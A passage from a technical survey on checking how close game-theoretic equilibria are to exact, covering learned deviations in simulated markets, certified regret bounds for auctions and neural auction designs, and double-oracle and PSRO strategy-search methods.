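Whether this refutes the equilibrium depends on whether the coin flip is a rule of the base game. If it is, the free learner was playing a different game. If it is only a limitation of zero-intelligence strategies, the equilibrium in the short, quiet market has a regret of at least 52.6, more than four-fifths of the payoff. The second reading is closer to a real exchange, which doesn't tell its customers whether to buy or sell. Wright considers the bound learner the fairer comparison, which is reasonable for testing how well the 13 strategies had been tuned. But it gives less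 reason to trust the market model, because all 13 share the limitation.

### Checking that the learner can succeed

A learner may find no profitable deviation because it is incapable of finding one. Wright therefore ran *positive controls*, tests in which a profitable deviation should exist and the learner ought to find it. In each market, the other traders used an arbitrary half-and-half mixture of two zero-intelligence strategies, and the learner was still bound by the coin flip. Q-learning raised the payoff from 54.68 to 61.11 (12 percent) in the short, quiet market, from 431.71 to 471.85 (9 percent) in the busy one, and from 193.53 to 231.88 (20 percent) in the long one. All three gains were well beyond the margin of error.

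The learners had also passed tests on standard problems, such as finding the shortest path through a maze, but success on those problems was a poor substitute for a control in the game itself. Wright's third learner, POMCP, simulates many possible futures before each action. It came close to its published results on a solitaire version of Battleship with about 2,000 simulated futures per move. In the market, each simulation took so long that Wright could run at most 1,000 per action, and often fewer.

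When POMCP could choose its side freely, its average payoff was 446 ± 66 in the busy market and 235 ± 50 in the long one, neither significantly above the equilibrium payoff. Sarsa had found strategies with payoffs of 561 and 385 in the same markets. An analyst who relied on POMCP alone would therefore have missed deviations that gain about 135 and 153 over the equilibrium. When the coin flip determined its side in the busy market, POMCP did worse than choosing actions at random.

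The positive controls support Wright's conclusion that the three equilibria don't have large regret under the coin flip, at least against strategies like the learner's. In the abstract, Wright goes further and says the regret is "likely" to be "negligible", but the measurements are too imprecise to establish that. At the upper ends of the confidence intervals, the learned strategies would gain about 5, 4 and 9 percent over the equilibrium payoffs.

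Payoffs in these markets are extremely noisy. One learned strategy in the short, quiet market averaged about 61 per session, but individual sessions ranged from about −17,000 to 24,000, with a standard deviation of 1,356. After 100,000 sessions, the confidence interval for its average ran from 53.5 to 69.7. Estimating that average to within 1 percent of the equilibrium payoff would take about 17 million sessions, or about 50 hours on one of the processor cores that Wright used.

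### A more precise test

In *Evaluating the Stability of Non-Adaptive Trading in Continuous Double Auctions*, Wright and Wellman (2018) designed a test that could detect smaller gains. Their market had 16 ordinary traders and one market maker, and each ordinary trader arrived about 24 times per session. The coin flip applied to everyone, including the learner.

Wright and Wellman began with ten zero-intelligence strategies and computed equilibria for 101 lists drawn from them: each strategy alone, 30 random lists each of two, five and eight strategies, and the full list of ten. Many lists shared an equilibrium, which left 20 distinct equilibria. They measured the regret of each one against all ten strategies, most of which were held-out deviations for the shorter lists, and trained a Q-learner against it.

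For the held-out test, they simulated each of the ten deviations 50,000 times, then repeatedly gave 2,500 more runs to whichever deviation had the highest plausible payoff. They stopped when no deviation could plausibly beat the equilibrium, or after 800,000 runs. This puts most of the computation into the deviations most likely to be profitable.

The Q-learner observed five things:

- the profit available from trading immediately;
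- its private value for the next share;
- how favourable recent trade prices had been;
- whether it had to buy or sell;
- the time since the last trade.

These observations gave 162 possible situations, and in each one the learner picked one of the ten zero-intelligence strategies to follow until its next arrival. It therefore had $10^{162}$ strategies, including the ten originals, which it could reproduce by making the same choice in every situation. Unlike the learner in Wright's earlier design, it could play the strategies on the list and see recent prices.

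Wright and Wellman trained for a million sessions against each equilibrium, then replayed the apparent best strategy for another million. For all 20 equilibria, the learned strategy earned more than the equilibrium payoff, which was below the lower end of the 95 percent confidence interval for the strategy's payoff.

The gains were small when the list was long. The learner gained an average of 4.4 against equilibria of eight-strategy lists and 4.7 against equilibria of the full list. The latter gain is about 1 percent of the roughly 462 that traders already earned there. In one equilibrium of the full list, every trader demanded a profit of between 380 and 420 but accepted half of it for an immediate trade. A trader earned 461.8 in that equilibrium, and the learned strategy earned 468.1. Switching to a badly chosen zero-intelligence strategy would have lowered a trader's payoff by more than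 the learned strategy raised it.

Longer lists had lower regret in both tests, but regret fell towards zero only in the held-out test, as it must once the list includes all ten strategies. The learner's advantage over the best of the ten hardly changed, averaging between 3.0 and 4.4 points across list lengths. A reader who saw only the held-out results would conclude that adding strategies had nearly solved the problem. The learned results show that a small part of the regret came from a limitation that all ten strategies shared.

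Wright and Wellman examined ten learned strategies to find out what the list had been missing. On average, the learner demanded slightly less profit than the equilibrium traders, 379 against 400. It demanded less in 56 percent of its arrivals and more in 25 percent, mostly when a good immediate trade was available or recent prices had been favourable. The other traders ignored both when choosing their demands. The immediate profit was the most useful signal. Recent prices, which the learner in Wright's 2016 study had lacked, were the second most useful.

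The parameter $\eta$ lets a zero-intelligence trader accept part of its desired profit immediately, so even this simple trader responds a little to the market. Wright and Wellman repeated the experiment with $\eta$ fixed at 1 for everyone except the learner, so that the others always demanded the full amount. The learner's average gain rose from 4.7 to 10.9. They conclude that the simple rule provides much of the benefit of adapting to the market. But the learner could still use the original strategies with $\eta=0.5$, and some of its gain may have come from those alone.

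Wright and Wellman regard their results as support for using zero-intelligence traders in market studies, provided the analyst first finds an equilibrium over many parameter settings. The evidence is good for the market they tested, where a single trader had little to gain from a cleverer strategy. It doesn't show how prices or total profits would change if all the traders adapted. It also doesn't contradict the 2016 results, because the markets differed and a gain of 1 percent would have been far too small for the earlier experiment to detect.

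### How much a failed search should count

The value of a failed search depends on how likely it was to succeed. Suppose a learner with a given budget finds a deviation of at least some size with probability $q$ if one exists, and never reports one that doesn't. If an analyst at first considers such a deviation as likely as not, then after one failed search the probability is

$$\frac{1-q}{2-q}.$$

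This is 9 percent for $q=0.9$, so the failure is strong evidence, but it is 41 percent for $q=0.3$, in which case the analyst has learned very little.

Positive controls can be used to estimate $q$, but it takes many of them to show that $q$ is high. Wright's Q-learner succeeded in three out of three. Even if these cases were independent and typical, a learner with $q=0.37$ would succeed three times in a row about 5 percent of the time. It would take 20 successes out of 20 to rule out values below about 0.86 with the same confidence.

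The controls should also be about as hard as the real search. A learner can easily find gains against arbitrary profiles, because the players haven't adjusted to one another. Wright's profiles allowed gains of 9 to 20 percent, so they don't show whether the learner would have found a gain of 1 percent. An analyst can make a harder control by removing one strategy, computing the equilibrium of the remaining strategies, and checking whether the learner finds a deviation at least as good as the one removed.

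Wright and Wellman's short lists worked in much this way. Their learner nearly always did at least as well as the best held-out strategy. In a few cases it did worse, although it could have played that strategy exactly. Wright and Wellman attribute this to insufficient training or to the instability of Q-learning when a player can't observe everything. These cases are useful because they show how far the learner can fall short of a known target.

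A report of a failed search should therefore include the training budget, since a budget that is enough for one learner can be far too small for another. In Wright's maze problem, Sarsa found the shortest paths after 4,000 runs, while Q-learning needed a million, even with a technique that lets it reuse past experience. If both had stopped at 10,000 runs, only Sarsa's result would have been a fair guide to how short the paths could be. The report should also include the number of training attempts and the number of fresh runs used to evaluate the best strategy found, because with too few runs a small gain can go unnoticed even after the learner has found it.

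A learner that had no part in building the equilibrium also provides a better test. Schvartzman and Wellman's procedure ends when Q-learning can no longer improve on the current equilibrium, so that learner has already failed at least once to improve on each equilibrium the procedure returns. Running it again with the same inputs and actions mostly checks whether the last attempt was unlucky. A learner that sees different information, or can take different actions, has a better chance of finding a better response that the procedure missed.

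## Proving that no large deviation was missed

A search can miss a profitable deviation. To rule out a large one, an analyst needs an *upper bound* on full-game regret, a number that no deviation's gain can exceed, whether or not anyone has tried that deviation. In the painting auction, a short calculation shows that no rule beats the best response given earlier. If the rivals offer 40 percent of their values, a bidder with value $v$ who bids $b\le 40$ wins with probability $(b/40)^2$ and so earns $(v-b)(b/40)^2$ on average. This is highest when $b$ is two-thirds of $v$, or 40 if that is lower. Since this bid is optimal at every value, no bidding rule can gain more than 4. Most games have no such formula, so the analyst needs a computer to find the best response or to bound what it could earn.

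### Exact best responses

If a game has finitely many states, a computer can find an exact best response in one pass through the game, without trying strategies one at a time. It works backwards from the end. At each of the player's last decisions, it finds the action with the highest expected payoff, then uses that payoff to evaluate the decision before it. Where the player can't see something, such as the opponent's cards, the computer weights each possibility by the probability that chance and the opponent's known strategy lead to it.

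In a large game, even one pass can take too long. Two-player limit Texas hold'em, a form of poker with fixed bet sizes, has $9.17\times10^{17}$ states. Visiting them all would take ten years at three billion states per second, according to Johanson, Waugh and colleagues (2011), in *Accelerating Best Response Calculation in Large Extensive Games*. They made the calculation feasible in four ways:

- **Handling all of a player's possible hands together.** The opponent acts without knowing which of up to 1,326 hands the player holds, so the program can look up the opponent's strategy once for all of them. They estimate that this made the calculation about 110 times faster.
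- **Sorting hands by strength.** Running totals of the probability of weaker and stronger hands replace a comparison of every pair, which makes evaluating the end of a game 7.7 times faster.
- **Merging equivalent suits.** This makes the set of situations to examine 21.5 times smaller.
- **Splitting the game into 24,570 independent parts**, which many processors can solve at the same time.

The calculation takes 76 days of processor time, or just over a day on 72 processors. None of the four steps is an approximation, though merging suits is valid only if the strategy under test also treats them alike. The result is the strategy's exact exploitability, apart from rounding. The calculation revealed wide differences between competition programs with similar tournament results. Exploitability averaged over the two positions at the table is half the sum of the two players' full-game regrets,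 so neither regret can be more than twice that average.

### Bounding the gain between grid points

In most auction models, values and bids can be any number in a range, so there are infinitely many states to visit. An analyst who restricts the bids to make the problem finite again measures regret only in the restricted game. Bosshard, Bünz and colleagues (2018) call this the *false precision problem* in *Computing Bayes-Nash Equilibria in Combinatorial Auctions with Verification*. In their extreme example, the analyst allows only bids of zero, so everyone bidding zero is an exact equilibrium of the restricted game.

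They study *combinatorial auctions*, where bidders can bid on bundles of goods. Their program first searches for an equilibrium and then verifies it separately, so the search can use any shortcut. It starts from truthful bidding and repeatedly moves each bidder's strategy part of the way towards a best response. It computes bids only at selected values and draws straight lines between them. For a bidder who wants one bundle, the verification then works as follows:

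1. Divide the range of possible values into cells, with a grid point at each boundary.
2. Turn the strategy into steps. Throughout each cell, the bidder makes the bid that the original strategy assigns to the cell's lowest value.
3. At each grid point, search the full range of bids for the best one and record its expected payoff.
4. At both ends of each cell, subtract what the cell's fixed bid would earn from the best-response payoff. The largest difference, over all cells and bidders, is the bound.

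In symbols, if $s(w)$ is the fixed bid in the cell from $w$ to $w'$, and $u^{BR}$ is the best-response payoff, a bidder's regret is at most

$$\max_{[w,w')}\;\max_{z\in\{w,w'\}}\big[u^{BR}(z)-u(z,s(w))\big].$$

Checking the ends of each cell is enough if the rivals' values are independent of the bidder's own. A given bid then has the same chance of winning and the same expected payment whatever the bidder's value. Its expected payoff is the value times the chance of winning, minus the expected payment, which is a straight line in the value. The best-response payoff at each value is the highest of all these lines, so it forms a *convex* curve, meaning that between any two of its points it never rises above the straight line joining them. Within a cell, the gain from deviating is therefore at most the gap between two straight lines, which is largest at one end.

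For example, suppose the rivals in the painting auction offer 40 percent, and consider the cell of values from 30 to 40. The bidder bids 20 at every value in the cell and wins a quarter of the time. At a value of 30, that is the best bid and earns 2.5. At a value of 40, it earns 5, while the best bid, about 26.7, earns 5.93. So a bidder with a value in this cell can gain at most 0.93 by bidding differently. If the cell runs only from 30 to 35, the bound falls to 0.22.

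The earlier argument with a grid of strategies failed in auctions because payoffs jump when a bid passes a rival's. Here the grid is over values, and the payoff from a fixed bid never jumps as the value changes. Bosshard and colleagues therefore need no assumptions about how the auction chooses winners or sets prices. Their assumptions concern the bidders:

- Each bidder's payoff is the value of what they win minus what they pay, which excludes bidders who dislike risk.
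- Values lie in a bounded range.
- Bidders' values are independent, which excludes, for example, an oil field whose worth each bidder estimates from a separate survey.

The bound covers every value a bidder might have, so it is stricter than a bound on average regret. When everyone in the painting auction bids 40 percent of their value, the average gain from a best response is 4, but a bidder with a value of 75 can gain 9.7 by bidding 40 instead of 30.

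They tested the method on a standard auction with two goods and three bidders. Two of the bidders each want one good, which they value at up to 1, and the third wants the pair, valued at up to 2. In all 800 runs, covering 16 versions of this auction, the program reported a regret below 0.00001, with a median time of 107 seconds. In eight of the versions, some bidders' values were correlated, so the upper bound on regret doesn't apply, and the reported regret is only the largest gain found on a dense grid. In the other eight, with 8,192 grid points, the average upper bound and the average estimate from the grid agreed to machine precision.

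For a larger auction, with eight goods and six bidders who each want either of two bundles, they reported a bound of 0.0019 under two payment rules. The computation took 198 processor-hours when winners paid their bids and 3,921 under *VCG-nearest*, a more complicated rule common in practice. Verification took about three-quarters of the time under VCG-nearest.

The theorem's guarantee requires the exact best-response payoff at each grid point in step 3, but the program behind these figures estimates it using a local search and averages over random draws, 200,000 of them in the larger auction. If the search misses the best bid at some grid point, the reported bound can be too low. Bosshard and colleagues also give no confidence intervals for the sampling error. The small auction, whose exact equilibria are known, offers some reassurance. The program's bids were always within 0.0039 of those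 equilibria, and one initial disagreement turned out to be an error in the published formula. The larger auction cannot be checked this way because no exact solution is available.

### Auctions with several rounds

In a sequential auction, the best bid in the second round depends on what the first round revealed, and there are infinitely many possible histories. Thoma, Bosshard and Seuken (2023), in *Computing Perfect Bayesian Equilibria in Sequential Auctions with Verification*, summarise each history by the goods already sold and what everyone now believes about each bidder's value. This lets their program solve one round at a time, starting from the last. They then extend the convexity argument to bound how much a bidder could gain by deviating in the original auction. The bound applies after every history, so it also covers a bidder who changes strategy partway through. The bound requires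 beliefs about different bidders to be independent, and the verification procedure only approximates it.

In 2021, Martin Bichler and colleagues in Munich trained neural networks to bid by playing against one another. They estimated regret from samples and gave no error bounds, as Pieroth and Sandholm (2024) note in *Verifying Approximate Equilibrium in Auctions*. Bichler's group later proved error bounds for a method that divides values and bids into a grid, but only for single-item auctions in which the analyst knows the exact distribution of values.

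Pieroth, Kohring and Bichler (2023), in *Equilibrium Computation in Multi-Stage Auctions and Contests*, extended the neural-network approach to games with several stages. Their verifier normally divides each range of observations and actions into 64 steps, simulates about two million games, and works backwards to a best response. They prove that as the grid becomes finer and the number of simulations grows without limit, the estimated regret becomes at least as high as the true regret against smooth deviations that don't randomise. But the theorem requires payoffs to change continuously, which they don't when someone wins or loses an indivisible good. It also gives no error bound for any particular grid, so the reported figures are estimates.

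Some of those estimates are too low. In a sequence of four first-price auctions, the average estimated regret for one training method was −0.0016. True regret can't be negative, so the estimate was at least 0.0016 too low. Pieroth and colleagues attribute negative figures to the coarseness of the grid. Using too few simulations pushes estimates up, through the selection bias described earlier. The two errors can partly cancel, so an estimate near zero doesn't prove that both are small.

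Better evidence comes from the sequential auctions with known equilibria, where the learned strategies earned within 0.0003 of the equilibrium strategies on average. This comparison is not possible in the new settings, such as second-price auctions with risk-averse bidders who are unsure what the good is worth, so the only evidence there is the verifier's estimates of 0.0015 to 0.0019.

A finer grid doesn't always help the verifier find the best response. Pieroth and colleagues describe a game in which one player rewards the other only for choosing exactly $\sqrt2$. A grid of halves, quarters, eighths and so on never contains that number, so the verifier never finds the best response. They exclude such cases by requiring the opponents' strategies to be smooth. Finer grids and longer games also take much more computation. Verification takes about two minutes for a two-stage game and five hours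 for a similar one with four stages.

### Accounting for every error

Pieroth and Sandholm prove an upper bound that accounts for both sampling error and grid error in single-round sealed-bid auctions, including combinatorial ones. The analyst draws $N$ samples of the rivals' bids, finds the largest average gain over a grid of values and bids, and adds an allowance for each kind of error.

The grid allowance depends on how closely the jumps in payoff bunch together. Suppose that, for any bid, at most $m$ of the $N$ samples have a jump within a distance $w$ of it. If payoffs lie between −1 and 1, and change at a rate of at most $L$ away from the jumps, then moving a bid by $w$ changes its average payoff by at most

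$$\frac{N-m}{N}\,Lw+\frac{2m}{N}.$$

This is small if the rivals' bids are well spread out. To ensure that they are, Pieroth and Sandholm assume that no small range of values is too likely and that bids rise neither too slowly nor too fast as values rise. Their proof therefore doesn't cover bidding rules with flat stretches, such as bidding the seller's minimum price over a whole range of values.

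For independent values, the sampling allowance is

$$4\sqrt{\frac{2d}{N}\log\frac{eN}{d}}+2\sqrt{\frac{2}{N}\log\frac{2n}{\delta}},$$

where $n$ is the number of bidders, $d$ measures the complexity of the auction's payoffs, and the whole bound holds with probability at least $1-3\delta$. With three bidders, a million samples, 97 percent confidence and $d=1$, this comes to 0.029. Reducing it to 0.0019, the figure for the eight-good auction, would take about 300 million samples. A real combinatorial auction would need far more, because the bound on $d$ more than doubles with each extra good. A complete guarantee can therefore be much weaker than an estimate from the same amount of computation.

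Pieroth and Sandholm also allow bidders' values to depend on one another, but the bound then covers only regret averaged over the bidder's own information. The analyst must group bidders with similar information and bound how much their beliefs about rivals differ within each group, which is hard in general.

### Auctions designed by neural networks

A designer can look for an auction in which bidders have little reason to misstate their values, rather than for an equilibrium of a given auction. In 2019, Paul Dütting and colleagues introduced RegretNet to find such auctions. This neural network takes everyone's bids and outputs each bidder's payment and chance of winning each item. Training raises the seller's revenue while penalising regret, which here is the most a bidder could gain from a false report, given the others' reports. *Optimal-er Auctions through Attention* (2022) explains that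 the penalty's settings control the trade-off between revenue and regret.

The training program measures regret by adjusting a bidder's report in small steps, each in the direction that raises the bidder's payoff. This gradient search is local, so it can miss the best false report, and the training then doesn't correct for that report.

*Certifying Strategyproof Auction Networks* (Curry, Goldstein and colleagues, 2020) gives a way to compute the most a bidder can gain by misreporting. Most units in such a network output either zero or a linear function of their inputs, and the paper replaces the network's curved functions with ones made of straight pieces. The network is then linear once you know which piece each unit is using. An *integer program* represents these choices with variables that must be 0 or 1. A solver can then find the best of all possible reports, because it can rule out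 large groups of combinations without trying each one.

The original RegretNet charges each bidder a fraction of the reported value of what they win, so truthful bidders never lose money. This payment rule multiplies two unknowns, which makes the program harder to solve. Curry and colleagues also tried letting the network choose payments freely while penalizing overcharging during training. The table shows some of their results for the first bidder, averaged over random sets of values. Each item is worth between 0 and 1, so a bidder's payoff can't exceed 2.

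| Auction | Payments | Regret from gradient search | Certified regret | Seconds per certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 bidder, 2 items | Fraction of value | 0.003 | 0.004 | 7.2 |
| 1 bidder, 2 items | Free, with penalty | 0.009 | 0.011 | 0.03 |
| 2 bidders, 2 items | Fraction of value | 0.008 | 0.013 | 5.8 |
| 2 bidders, 2 items | Free, with penalty | 0.006 | 0.011 | 5.5 |

In the nine comparisons, gradient search found between 53 and 84 percent of the certified regret, even with 1,000 steps per search. The gradient-search and certified figures come from different random samples, but the gaps between them are too large to be due to chance. Most sets of values had very little regret, but a few had about 0.1, roughly ten times the average.

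Even small regret can make an auction look better than it is. With one bidder and two items, the learned auctions earned between 0.568 and 0.593, assuming the bidder reports truthfully. No auction in which truth-telling is always best can earn more than about 0.55. The learned auctions exceed this limit only because the bidder can gain by lying, and a bidder who did lie might pay less.

Each certificate covers every false report, but only for one set of true values. Curry and colleagues certified 1,000 random sets of values for most of these auctions, which gives a good estimate of average regret but no upper bound on regret at values they didn't sample. Certificates also take longer for larger auctions, averaging 161 seconds each with two bidders and three items.

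Pieroth and Sandholm describe 2023 work in which Curry and co-authors avoided the problem by training networks that can represent only auctions in which truth-telling is always best. The designer then needs no certificate of regret, but can't consider auctions outside that class.

### Deviations outside the model

An upper bound covers only the actions that the model allows. The rules of poker list every legal action, but auction models often leave some out. Eight goods can form 255 bundles, but Bosshard and colleagues let each bidder bid on only the two they want. Their bound of 0.0019 covers any pair of amounts for those two bundles, but not a bid on a third. In their equilibrium under VCG-nearest, some bidders overbid for a bundle they value little so that they pay less for the one they expect to win. A bid on an unwanted bundle might have a similar effect, so leaving these bids out could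 matter. The bounds for auctions also assume that each bidder acts alone under one name, so they don't cover collusion or false-name bids.

Full-game regret also leaves out gains that would require information the bidders don't have. In the true equilibrium of the painting auction, everyone offers two-thirds of their value, each bidder makes 8.3 on average, and full-game regret is zero. A bidder who could see the rivals' bids first would bid just above the higher one whenever that was profitable, and would make 16.7 on average.

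## Adding best responses one round at a time

A strategy that beats a supposed equilibrium is also an obvious candidate for the list. The *double-oracle* algorithm builds a whole list this way. McMahan, Gordon and Blum (2003), in *Planning in the Presence of Cost Functions Controlled by an Adversary*, developed it for a robot that has to cross a room while an opponent tries to watch it. The robot chooses a path and the opponent chooses where to put sensors, neither knowing the other's choice. There are far too many paths to list. But if the probability of each sensor placement is known, a standard shortest-path program quickly finds the best path. An *oracle* is any procedure like this that returns a best response, and the algorithm needs one for each player:

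1. Start with any one strategy for each player.
2. Compute an equilibrium of the restricted game.
3. Find each player's best response to that equilibrium in the base game.
4. If no response earns more than the equilibrium does, stop. Otherwise, add the responses to the list and return to step 2.

If the base game is finite and the responses are exact, the algorithm always stops at an equilibrium of the base game. It continues only when some response earns a player more than the current equilibrium does. That response can't already be on the list, because no listed strategy improves on an equilibrium of the restricted game. So each such round adds at least one new strategy, and a finite game has only finitely many to add. When the algorithm stops, the best responses in the base game gain nothing, so no other strategy can either.

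In a two-player zero-sum game, an analyst can also stop early with a known error. Player 1's best response gives the most player 1 could earn against player 2's current mixture, and player 2's best response gives the least player 1's current mixture could earn. The value of the game lies between these two payoffs, and their difference is the sum of the players' full-game regrets.

McMahan and colleagues tried seven versions of the robot problem, with between 16 and 328 sensor placements. The algorithm needed between 14 and 47 rounds. In one version it took 18 seconds, while solving the game directly took nearly two and a half hours.

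### When the best response is learned

In most simulated games, nobody can compute an exact best response. In 2017, Marc Lanctot and colleagues introduced policy-space response oracles (PSRO), which uses a learned response instead. *Policy Space Response Oracles*, a 2024 survey by Bighashdel, Wang and colleagues, describes three differences between PSRO and double oracle: the responses usually come from reinforcement learning, the payoffs come from simulation, and the learner may train against a profile other than the current equilibrium.

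The proof above no longer works, because its last step relies on exact best responses. If the learned strategy gains $g$ and falls short of the true best response by $\varepsilon$, the player's regret is $g+\varepsilon$. The analyst can measure $g$ but usually does not know $\varepsilon$. When the process stops because $g$ is zero, the profile may be an equilibrium, or the learner may have missed a profitable deviation. The survey uses the existing term *resource-bounded Nash equilibrium* for such a profile, meaning that no profitable deviation was found with the available resources.

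According to the survey, PSRO still eventually reaches an equilibrium of a finite game if the learner always has some chance of finding a profitable deviation when one exists. But this guarantee holds only if the analyst keeps trying after failures instead of stopping at the first one.

### Why regret can rise between rounds

In the 4 by 4 game, regret rose when the analyst added strategies in a bad order, but it can also rise when every addition is an exact best response. *Anytime PSRO for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (McAleer, Wang and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with three strategies. Strategy 2 beats strategy 1 by 1, strategy 3 beats strategy 2 by 2, and strategies 1 and 3 draw. If both players start with strategy 1, each can gain 1 by switching to the best response, strategy 2, so their regrets add up to 2. After double oracle adds strategy 2, both players switch to it. Each can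 now gain 2 by switching to strategy 3, so their regrets add up to 4, and an analyst who ran out of time here would have done better to stop a round earlier.

McAleer and colleagues avoid this by changing step 2. Their *anytime double oracle* gives each player the mixture of listed strategies with the highest guaranteed payoff against any opposing strategy in the base game. In a two-player zero-sum game, these mixtures form the minimum-regret constrained profile when regret is summed over the players. With strategies 1 and 2 on the list, each player uses strategy 1 two-thirds of the time. An opponent can then gain two-thirds by playing either strategy 2 or strategy 3, so the summed regret is 4/3 instead of 4.

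As with any minimum-regret profile, this sum never rises as the list grows, though it may stay the same. In the example, strategies 2 and 3 are equally good responses to the mixture. A program that kept choosing strategy 2, which is already on the list, would never get the sum below 4/3. When responses are tied, the method therefore has to choose one that isn't on the list yet, if there is one.

The method needs more computation because it considers the opponent's whole strategy set in every round. In larger games, McAleer and colleagues approximate the mixture by repeatedly adjusting it against new best responses. Their experiments on Leduc poker used 100 rounds of best-response updates for each addition to the list. Regret was lower than with double oracle for most of the run, but the two methods finished at about the same level. A version that needs less computation keeps training a single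 learner while the mixture changes. It has no guarantee, though its regret seldom rose in their tests.

Wang and Wellman (2023), in *Regularization for Strategy Exploration in Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis*, suggest a simpler method: stopping the search for the restricted equilibrium before it finishes. The unfinished profiles tended to have lower full-game regret than the exact equilibria, and responses to them improved the list of strategies faster. This method also has no guarantee, but it needs no additional best responses.

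### How many rounds it can take

Double oracle could in principle add every strategy in the game before it stops. Zhang and Sandholm (2024), in *Exponential Lower Bounds on the Double Oracle Algorithm in Zero-Sum Games*, show that it can come close to doing so even when one strategy per player would be enough for an equilibrium.

In their game, each player picks a whole number from 0 to $n-1$. The larger number wins 1 point from the smaller, or 2 points if it is larger by exactly 1. Equal numbers draw. The only equilibrium is for both players to pick $n-1$. But the best response to any smaller number is the next one up, because that wins 2 instead of 1. If both players start at 0, double oracle adds 1, then 2, then 3, and so on up to $n-1$. Each player's regret stays at 2 until the last step, so stopping early doesn't give a good approximation of the equilibrium.

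The players can enter their numbers as binary digits, one at a time, without seeing each other's choices. A game with 30 such moves is easy to describe but gives each player more than a billion strategies. Double oracle needs at least 350 million rounds on average, even if the starting numbers are random. A better tie-breaking rule would not help, because each round has only one equilibrium and one best response per player.

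So even when a short list of strategies is sufficient, best responses may not lead to it quickly. Best responses can also produce a good approximation with a fairly short list when an exact equilibrium needs a long one. In another of Zhang and Sandholm's games, one player tries to guess a string of $k$ binary digits that the other chooses. An exact equilibrium needs all $2^k$ strings, but after $2t$ rounds no player can gain more than $1/t$ by switching strategies.

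The bounds are weaker for games that unfold as a tree. Zhang and Sandholm's examples for these games require the algorithm to start at an unlucky point and make the worst possible choice whenever there are several equilibria. Their zero-sum tree example also requires the worst choice among tied responses, and it fails if the algorithm adds only responses that gain at least some fixed positive amount. They say that in practice double oracle usually needs only tens or hundreds of rounds, even in very large games.

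*Virtual Double Oracle* (Wang, Aristi Reina and Papadaki, 2026) gives each new strategy the weight it would have earned against the opponent's past play. In Kuhn poker, the list of strategies contained an equilibrium of the full game after about 20 best-response queries with this method, compared with about 55 when all weights were reset to be equal.

*CAP-DO* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied games in which an inspector and an attacker each choose three of 40 targets, so each has 9,880 strategies. A model trained on similar games proposed 50 starting strategies for each player. In all 150 test games, the algorithm then found a profile in which the two players' regrets summed to at most 5 percent of the payoff scale. It used an average of 4.4 best-response calculations. Checking a profile takes two, one for each player, so the algorithm typically added strategies no more than twice.

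Success depended heavily on the starting list. In a smaller version with 4,060 strategies per player and at most three rounds of additions, starting from the proposals succeeded in 88 percent of games, compared with less than 1 percent for an ordinary start. Only an analyst who has already solved many similar games can use this shortcut.

### Finding responses more cheaply and more broadly

PSRO normally trains each player's response separately in every round, so the number of training games depends on the number of players as well as the number of rounds. In *Sample-Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles with Joint Experience Best Response*, Bighashdel, Simão and Oliehoek (2026) instead record one set of games per round and train all the players' responses on it. With two players, this halves the number of training games.

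Simply reusing the records worked in Kuhn poker, but in the larger Leduc poker, regret leveled off higher than with ordinary PSRO. The records held little evidence about good deviations, a common problem in offline learning. The best remedy was to have each player follow the response being trained about half the time during the recorded games. This brought regret close to that of ordinary PSRO, and training separate responses in every tenth round closed the remaining gap.

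A theorem bounds the final regret under this remedy, but the bound is uninformative at the setting that worked best. If players depart from the current profile with probability $\delta$, and each learner comes within $\varepsilon$ of a best response to the altered profile, then final regret is at most $\varepsilon+2R\delta$, where $R$ is the difference between the highest and lowest possible payoffs. At the best setting, $\delta=0.5$, the bound is $\varepsilon+R$, and no deviation can gain more than $R$ anyway. The evidence for the method is therefore experimental, and it is fairly convincing for poker, where the researchers measured regret with exact best responses.

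A broader search trains several responses and then decides which to keep. In *Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) first prove two results that suggest why this might help. For any rule that chooses the training target using only the payoffs of listed strategies, and for any game size, there is a game in which the rule either never reaches an equilibrium or has to add every strategy first. But if an equilibrium of that game uses $S$ strategies, a rule with access to the full game's payoffs could reach it within $S+2$ rounds.

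No analyst of a large game has all those payoffs, so their program, Global PSRO, relies on estimates. It trains responses to many mixtures of the listed strategies. For each response, it estimates the lowest full-game regret that any mixture could achieve if that response were added to the list. It keeps the response with the lowest estimate, along with another that it trained while making that estimate.

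One test of Global PSRO used Goofspiel, a bidding game played with 13 cards per player. After 154 million simulation steps, the lowest regret achievable with Global PSRO's list of strategies was an estimated 0.046, compared with 0.193 for PSRO trained against restricted equilibria and 0.132 for the best of the other methods. These estimates rely on learned opponents, so they contain errors. The true value can't rise as a list grows, but Global PSRO's estimate rose from 0.056 to 0.084 partway through. Its final lead is larger than that discrepancy, so it is reasonably good evidence that the broader search helped. In Kuhn poker, where a short list soon resembles the whole game, ordinary PSRO did about as well.

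*Code-Space Response Oracles* (2026) uses language models to generate responses as code, which an analyst can read, rather than as neural networks.

### When to stop

Many analysts stop when the best response gains less than some threshold. In games with infinitely many strategies, this may be the only option, because double oracle may never stop by itself. Suppose an analyst of the painting auction starts at 40 percent and repeatedly adds the best fixed fraction. Each time, the newest fraction is the equilibrium of the list, and the fractions climb towards two-thirds without reaching it.

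| Everyone offers | Bidder's payoff | Most a bidder gains from another fraction | Seller's revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 15.0 | 2.0 | 30.0 |
| 49% | 12.7 | 0.79 | 37.0 |
| 56% | 11.0 | 0.29 | 42.0 |
| 60% | 9.9 | 0.10 | 45.2 |
| 63% | 9.3 | 0.03 | 47.2 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the analyst stops at 56 percent and can correctly claim that no fixed fraction gains more than 0.5, although the best bidding rule of any kind gains 0.64. The seller's revenue at 56 percent is only 42, compared with 50 at the true equilibrium.

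If the analyst computes exact best responses for every player and stops only when no player can gain more than $\tau$, regret is at most $\tau$. Wang, Liu and colleagues checked only the attacker's response in their inspection games. With the simpler of their two proposal models, the false-acceptance rate was 36 percent, because the inspector could still gain. If the responses are learned, the analyst can claim only that the learner used found no gain above $\tau$ with the training it was given.

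*Games Over Observation Spaces in Multi-Agent Capture the Flag* (2026) describes another common rule, which is to stop when the equilibrium payoff hardly changes between rounds. This rule puts no limit on regret. In Zhang and Sandholm's number game, if both players start at 0, the equilibrium payoff is 0 in every round, so the rule would end the process almost immediately, even though each player could still gain 2 by picking the next number.

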